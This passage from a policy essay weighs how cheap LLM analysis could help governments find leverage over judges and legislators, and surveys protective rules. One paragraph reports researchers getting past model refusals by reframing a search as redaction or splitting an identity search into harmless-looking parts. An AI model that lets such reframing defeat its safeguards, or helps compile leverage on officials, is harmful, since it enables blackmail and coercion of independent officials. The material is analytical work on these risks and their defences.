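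Better searches could help even more against a wide margin in a large legislature, but refusals and the risk of exposure reduce that advantage. In 2000 Montesinos needed ten of Peru's 69 opposition members. Under the assumptions of the court example, and if everyone yielded, better searches would raise his chance of getting a hold on at least ten from about 1 to 98 per cent. If half refused, he would on average threaten about 17 people and win over eight, two short of what he needed. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure for each person approached, the operation would be exposed about 58 per cent of the time.

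Montesinos could afford to bribe people instead of threatening them. McMillan and Zoido cite his bookkeeper's estimate that the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000, many times what a majority in Congress cost him. He had little reason to switch to threats, which might have made people talk, when they wanted to keep receiving the bribes.

Cheaper reading also helps only those who have material on the officials to read. In the estimate for 500 officials, an LLM saved little when the government had to copy phones first. A ruling party that controls the tax office, the police and the telephone regulator can get such material much more easily than an opposition party or a foreign company such as GoLaxy.

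A judge who rejects a threat can hurt the government only if people hear about it, so weak media make a refusal less damaging. People were unlikely to hear about one in Peru while Montesinos was paying the main television channels, and much more likely to in Colombia by 2010, after a year of reports on spying.

A gained vote is worth less if a later majority can undo it. In June 2015 Colombia's House voted 90 to 10 to restore the ban on presidential re-election (Associated Press, 2015). By then both Uribe and his successor, Juan Manuel Santos, had won second terms under the bought amendment. But Uribe had left office in 2010, so the 2004 vote did not lead to a decisive seizure of power.

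Pakistan's 27th Amendment may be harder to undo. It gives the president and the field marshal lifetime immunity from criminal proceedings, according to the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute, so repeal would take that protection away from the country's most powerful soldier. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) judged that the amendment had "decisively shifted the dial", but called the country's long-term path uncertain.

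Sometimes the leader has to wait for an election anyway. Peru's Tribunal ruled against Fujimori's third term in January 1997, but the election was not until April 2000. Congress had three years to deal with the judges, and a successful threat in 1997 would not have made the third term start any sooner. Uribe likewise could not use Colombia's amendment until the 2006 election. Nor does a faster search help a leader who already has enough votes. Pakistan's coalition held 233 seats in the lower house in November 2025, according to Dawn's *27th Constitutional Amendment Bill sails through Senate*, nine more than it needed.

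A close deadline has the opposite effect. Colombia's government could not reach Medina on the morning of 2 June 2004, and it had until the next day only because the committee postponed its vote for lack of television coverage. Pakistan's coalition passed the 26th Amendment only four days before the chief justice retired. An agency that starts reading an official's files a day before the vote will probably finish too late.

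Cheap reading by LLMs could therefore matter even to a government that wants only one vote. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a state can assign as many people as it likes to a valuable target. But it has to know the target in advance, and it may learn only days beforehand whose vote will decide a step. An LLM makes it affordable to screen all 500 officials ahead of time, so the file on the deciding official is ready when needed. No government is known to have done this.

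### Would fewer accomplices mean fewer leaks?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. The paper is mainly about the seizure itself, but a related argument applies to pressure on officials. Anyone who transcribes a judge's calls or opens a senator's loan file can object, talk to a reporter or testify later. If an AI agent does this work, fewer people are in a position to do any of these things.

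Suppose an operation employs 20 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and threatens one judge, who has a 25 per cent chance of going public. The total risk of exposure is about 39 per cent. If AI reduces the staff to two, the risk falls to about 26 per cent, nearly all of it due to the judge. How much AI helps keep an operation secret therefore depends on whether leaks come mostly from staff or from targets.

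Employees of Fannie Mae complained that senior officials had improperly ordered searches for mortgage papers, and a source inside the DAS talked to Semana. An employee apparently leaked GoLaxy's files over wages and working conditions. Software could do much of these employees' work. But in other cases the people who spoke out had taken the reward, as Medina had, or were targets, like Revoredo and the six Islamabad judges. An operator that replaces its analysts with software still cannot keep a threat secret from the person it threatens.

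With fewer staff, each one may also be able to do more damage by leaking. The administrator of a system that screens 500 officials can copy all the files at once, whereas a clerk who transcribes one judge's calls knows only about that judge. Montesinos's fall began with a single tape that his bookkeeper took.

Software usually records who searched for what. The US Government Accountability Office may be able to use such logs to trace how Pulte's agency found Cook's mortgage. But this check works only if somebody has kept the logs and an outsider can demand them, and a leader who controls the agency may be able to prevent both.

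The companies that supply the tools might also expose how they are used. NSO controlled the server that infected phones for Poland, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, and Anthropic banned and publicly described a criminal who used its programming agent for extortion. Models sometimes refuse such work, but not reliably. Carlini and colleagues had to tell a model that they wanted to black out personal data before it would search the Kennedy files, and it still refused 1,067 of about 84,000 pages. Lermen and colleagues report that an earlier researcher got round a model's safeguards by splitting the search for a person's identity into harmless-looking parts, but that their own agent didn't need to do this. A government can also avoid suppliers by running an open model, like the one that read the 540 photographs, on its own computers.

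Journalists and investigators can use AI too, as Brett Goldstein did with the GoLaxy documents. Reporters who obtained a large leak from an intelligence agency could now search it in days, in any major language. But the government could use the methods of Lermen and colleagues to look for the leaker among its employees' anonymous accounts, although these methods work badly on people who have written little.

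The argument about accomplices is therefore convincing for searches inside an agency whose logs no outsider can read, but much weaker for the threat itself. Even so, delaying a leak by a year or two may be enough if the step that the vote allows is hard to reverse, and a leak would probably take longer if fewer people knew about the operation. Medina's recorded interview remained unpublished for almost four years, and by the time Colombians saw it, Uribe was halfway through the second term that her vote had made possible.

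## Rules that protect officials who hold a deciding vote

A leader who must win three votes by threats is far less likely to succeed than one who needs a single vote. Lawmakers can influence that number in advance, because they decide how many judges hear a case, who picks them and how many votes a step requires. Other rules make it harder to collect information about an official, use it as a threat or check that the official obeyed. Nearly all these rules have drawbacks, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

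### Who hears a case, and how many votes it takes

Montesinos could send a sensitive case to a friendly judge because he had influence over assignments in Peru's lower courts. Drawing judges by lot removes that option. Suppose a court has 30 judges and the leader has a hold on some of them. The table shows the chance that those judges make up a majority of the ones drawn.

| Judges drawn | Leader has a hold on 6 of 30 | Leader has a hold on 18 of 30 |
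|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 9% | 65% |
| 5 | 4% | 70% |

Larger panels protect a court that is mostly independent, but they help a leader who already has a hold over most of the judges. Choosing judges by lot also fails if the government can withdraw a case and file it again, because five attempts turn a 20 per cent chance of a favourable draw into a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one. A court that draws from all its judges can't reserve tax cases for tax specialists, but drawing only from the specialists leaves fewer people for an agency to screen for leverage.

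Requiring more votes helps only if the leader's side is the one that needs them. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal needed six of its seven judges to strike down a law, so the government needed only two to keep a law in force. Suppose all seven judges initially oppose the leader, who has a 24 per cent chance of winning over each one, as in the earlier example with better searches. The leader then has a 53 per cent chance of winning over at least two. If four votes were enough to strike down a law, the leader would need to win over four judges, and the chance would be 6 per cent.

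The two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments applies to the leader's side, but it also blocks reforms that most voters want. In Mexico, it stopped a coalition with 85 of 128 senators from amending the constitution alone. It also gave the coalition a reason to press a single opposition senator, whose vote it would not have needed under a simple majority rule.

### France's ban on profiling judges

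In 2019 France banned reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. Deputies of the governing party proposed this wording in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The penalty is up to five years in prison, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*.

The same law promised the public free online access to court decisions, which would have made it easy to compare judges. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"* reports that the judges had been alarmed by published data suggesting some of them routinely rejected asylum applications. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a witness at the official inquiry before the law, writing as pommedeterresautee, recalls a broader fear there that profiles would help people target judges,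 choose a favourable court or run campaigns against individuals.

Artificial Lawyer's *France Bans Judge Analytics, 5 Years In Prison For Rule Breakers* (2019) asked whether it was right to shield named judges from statistical analysis. The case against the ban is strong. Shefet's *Profiling of judges* (2020) notes that such profiles are meant to show a judge's preferences and perhaps bias. An asylum seeker has good reason to want to know about both. The profiles could also expose a judge who suddenly began to rule for the government after taking a bribe.

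The ban probably gives judges little protection against a government. It deters companies and researchers, who publish what they find, but an intelligence service can run the same analysis in secret. Governments in the earlier cases also did not need statistics to find the deciding vote.

McMillan and Zoido write that after Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992, secret courts tried some terrorism suspects before judges who were hooded to protect them from reprisals. The hoods concealed the judges' identities from the defendants and the public, but presumably not from the government.

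### Judges' home addresses

In July 2020 a lawyer who had brought a case before the US judge Esther Salas went to her home, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. He had found her address in online directories. Congress responded in 2022 with the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act. *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) explains and defends the act.

The Act protects personal details of federal judges and their close relatives, such as home addresses, personal telephone numbers, number plates and children's schools. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, may not knowingly trade in these details. A broker or government agency must take them off the internet within 72 hours of a written request.

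If a broker ignores a judge's request, the judge cannot sue. Only the head of the federal courts' administrative office, or the chief judge of certain courts, can start a case, and they must do so through the Justice Department. A broker owes damages only if it knowingly disobeys a court order. Ciolli knew of no publicised enforcement action in the Act's first three years. The courts have instead helped judges use a commercial removal service.

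Judges' personal details are still easy to find. SC Media reported a study that found 56 per cent of 270 federal appeals judges may have had personal data on brokers' sites. Incogni, the company behind the study, sells data removal, so it benefits from alarming results. The Record's *Personal info on judges widely available online* reports that Incogni's researchers used an algorithm to match judges whose names or ages differed slightly between sites. Some matches may therefore be wrong.

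Congress provided $7.5 million in 2026 for state and local governments that want to help protect federal judges. The Federal Bar Association's *FBA CHD 2026 Talking Points and FAQs* (2026) calls this amount too little to meet demand. Months later, the call for applications had still not come out, according to the association's *GR Update July 2026* (2026).

New Jersey's version is much easier to enforce. Judges, prosecutors and police officers can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and they can transfer their claims to others. As many as 100 lawsuits followed in one month, many from people who had taken over the claims of thousands of officials. The state's supreme court upheld the law in June 2025. That September, a federal court struck down part of West Virginia's law because a publisher could be liable before anyone had asked it to remove the data.

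Critics say that these laws punish people for publishing true information. Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for stricter judicial ethics, warned that the federal bill could stop reporters from exposing bad judges. Ciolli replies that the laws regulate a trade in data and that the federal Act exempts news and comment on matters of public concern. The exemption lets a newspaper print that a judge owns a suspiciously expensive second home. But the Act also covers second homes, which may make it harder for a reporter to find the house in the first place.

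The more serious gap for the officials in this history is that the Act expressly allows brokers to share data with governments. Bowman and Dwyer (2026) describe how US law-enforcement agencies buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A government that wanted to pressure a judge could buy data in the same way, and its own Justice Department would decide whether to enforce the Act. The Act does not protect legislators. EPIC's *Data Broker Threats Public Officials* (2025) notes that the man accused of murdering the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman in June 2025 had used people-search sites to find his victims' homes.

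### Government databases and phones

The simplest way to keep an agency from misusing records is to stop it from collecting them. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, opposed the Justice Department's demand for unredacted voter lists from states. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae The Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC argues that the federal Privacy Act bars the department from collecting or keeping the lists because they record political activity that the Constitution protects. EPIC also calls the department's security measures inadequate.

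A purpose limit bars an agency from using records it already holds for anything except the task it collected them for. Such limits are weakest when the stated purpose is to fight crime, because that covers almost any search. Bill Pulte, for example, described his mortgage referrals as part of a fraud crackdown. A stricter rule would make an agency record its grounds for suspicion before anyone searches for an official's name, though this would slow some honest investigations.

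Access logs could show whether employees followed such a rule, provided that an outside body keeps a copy. A log showing that a clerk opened one senator's file suggests who the target is, but if an LLM reads the files of all 500 legislators, the log doesn't show which of them was the target. The log would also have to record what the user asked the model and what it answered, and that record would itself contain sensitive information about officials.

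Detection is the protection against spyware with the best support in the earlier cases. Poland's use of Pegasus fell sharply after Citizen Lab found it on Polish phones, though other things may have contributed. Apple and Google warn users they believe government hackers have targeted, and a judge who gets such a warning can go to the press before anyone makes a threat. But these warnings cannot help when an agency intercepts calls on the telephone company's network, as in Pakistan. Limits on spyware sales depend on the seller's government, which may want good relations with the buyer.

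### What AI developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from profiling people or monitoring their private information without authorisation from those people. Customers need OpenAI's approval for police or intelligence work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from compiling dossiers on people, or unmasking their anonymous accounts, in order to intimidate, harass or surveil them. Read literally, these rules cover most of the searches that would help someone blackmail a judge.

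Both companies make exceptions for governments. OpenAI can approve particular uses, but it still bars approved customers from using its tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade oversight. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

A ban on mass surveillance may not protect an individual judge. Anthropic describes one of its limits as covering "surveillance of Americans en masse", according to a Lawfare commentary that supports the company but says its red lines need refining. A file on one judge is not surveillance en masse, and a lawyer could argue that files on 500 legislators aren't either. The rule against dossiers meant to intimidate fits these cases better, but a customer is unlikely to state that purpose.

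The rules have some effect. Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic's model Claude available for "all lawful uses", but the company would not allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

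MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that in August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the wider restrictions, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that civilian agencies can still buy Claude, at a 40 per cent discount under an October agreement.

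The Pentagon has other suppliers. By May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One developer's refusal can therefore delay or embarrass a government, but is unlikely to stop it. No developer can enforce such rules on an open model running on an agency's own computers.

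### Hearings and secure tenure

Notice and a hearing before removal, which the US Supreme Court required in Lisa Cook's case, force the accuser to show evidence and give the official time to answer it. They also keep a guilty official in office for longer. Suspending the official in the meantime avoids this, but it also takes away the official's vote, which may be all the leader wants. In Peru, three empty seats were enough to stop the Tribunal from striking down laws. A substitute judge, drawn by lot from a list that the government did not choose, would reduce what a leader gains from a suspension.

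Secure tenure removes the threat of dismissal. Most Peruvian judges had lost tenure by 1997, and honest ones did not expose their corrupt colleagues, though the captured media may have been the main reason. The six Islamabad judges wrote their joint letter when the government could not yet transfer them without their consent. Neither case proves that tenure determined how the judges acted. Tenure does not protect a judge's relatives, and it also protects lazy and corrupt judges. A single long, non-renewable term limits that second problem and leaves the judge with no reappointment to worry about.

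### Immunity for officials who report

An official who has taken a bribe usually cannot report it without confessing to a crime. Yidis Medina's evidence helped convict three senior Colombian officials, but she received a sentence of almost four years, which does little to encourage others to come forward.

Dufwenberg and Spagnolo, in *Legalizing Bribe Giving*, model a proposal to stop punishing people who pay bribes for services they are entitled to, and to raise the fines for officials who take the bribes. In a modified version, payers get immunity only if they report the bribe. When an official's vote is bought, the government is the payer, so the immunity would have to go to the official instead.

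Such immunity could deter bribery even if few officials used it, because the buyer would have to worry that anyone approached might. If it raised each official's chance of going public with proof from 5 to 15 per cent, the risk of exposure from approaching ten officials would rise from 40 to 80 per cent. The risk from approaching one official would be only 15 per cent.

A reward would give officials another reason to report, but it would have to outweigh the bribes they would give up, which can add up to years of monthly payments. No reward can make a blackmailed official's secret private again, so investigators would have to take the report in confidence and keep the secret out of any public hearing.

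Sometimes the secret used for blackmail is itself a crime. McMillan and Zoido write that the Ukrainian state under President Leonid Kuchma collected information on judges, politicians and businesspeople, some of whom had evaded taxes or taken bribes, and that Kuchma controlled them by threatening to prosecute them. Immunity for yielding to blackmail would be useless to such people if prosecutors could still charge them with the original crime. Luz and Spagnolo, in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing*, describe a similar problem in public procurement, where a company that reports a price-fixing cartel may escape punishment for price-fixing but still be convicted of bribing officials.

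Broader immunity would tempt officials with something to hide to claim they had been threatened. Lawmakers could limit it to officials who report before the vote, produce evidence of the threat and pay back what they owe. In a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found that protecting whistle-blowers increased the number of reports, but unfounded reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. FREE Policy Briefs found only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reports in the United States, which pays some whistle-blowers. Neither source studied officials under political pressure, who could use a false accusation to bring down a rival.

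McMillan and Zoido put more weight on the news media, which they want protected from political influence and credible to the public. Peru's government had ways to influence the media besides bribes. State advertising rose by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999, and the government let media companies work off tax debts by running free advertisements. An official who reports a threat needs an outlet that can afford to publish it, so rules on how governments place advertisements also matter.

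### Secret ballots

A secret ballot defeats the nearly free method of buying a committee that Dal Bó describes, because the buyer can no longer reward individual votes. It protects less when only one vote is in doubt. If a nine-member body has four certain supporters and four certain opponents, the result shows how the ninth member voted.

Secrecy works better when several members are undecided. Suppose three votes on each side are certain and the buyer has paid one of the other three members. If the proposal passes by five votes to four, two of those three voted yes, but the buyer cannot tell whether the member who took the money was one of them.

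But a secret ballot also prevents voters from seeing how their legislators voted. After Mexico's Senate vote, the opposition party PAN could start to expel Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez because his vote was public. With a secret ballot, the party could only have suspected him. A legislator who doesn't fear voters' anger may also ask for a smaller bribe, which offsets some of the protection that secrecy provides.

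Secret voting suits courts better than parliaments, because judges are not supposed to answer to voters for individual rulings. French courts already publish their judgments without saying how each judge voted. But the public then cannot tell which judges gave in to pressure.

### When protection shelters the corrupt

The rules that stop a government from searching a judge's records also help a judge who takes bribes. *Judges under corruption stress* (Mazur, 2024) draws on leaked files about corruption in Slovakia. A strict ban on using leaked private material might have kept such files from the public. Immunity can also let an official keep a career that a trial would have ended.

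One answer is to allow investigations of officials, but only by people whom the leader cannot appoint or dismiss and whose budget the leader cannot cut. Pulte cut his own inspector general's budget, and Pakistan's government proposed to choose the commission that would examine its intelligence officers. Legislators are not automatically safer investigators. When a congressional committee was investigating the source of Montesinos's money, he bribed one of its members, Ernesto Gamarra, to steer the inquiry away from him.

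Lawmakers could give the task and a fixed budget to three investigators, drawn by lot for each case from a list that the government and opposition both accept. An agency would need the consent of two of them to open an official's file, and officials could report threats to them in confidence. This would slow honest investigations, and parties that distrust each other might never agree on the list. The investigators would also learn secrets that a blackmailer would want, so they would have to keep access logs and delete anything that proved irrelevant.
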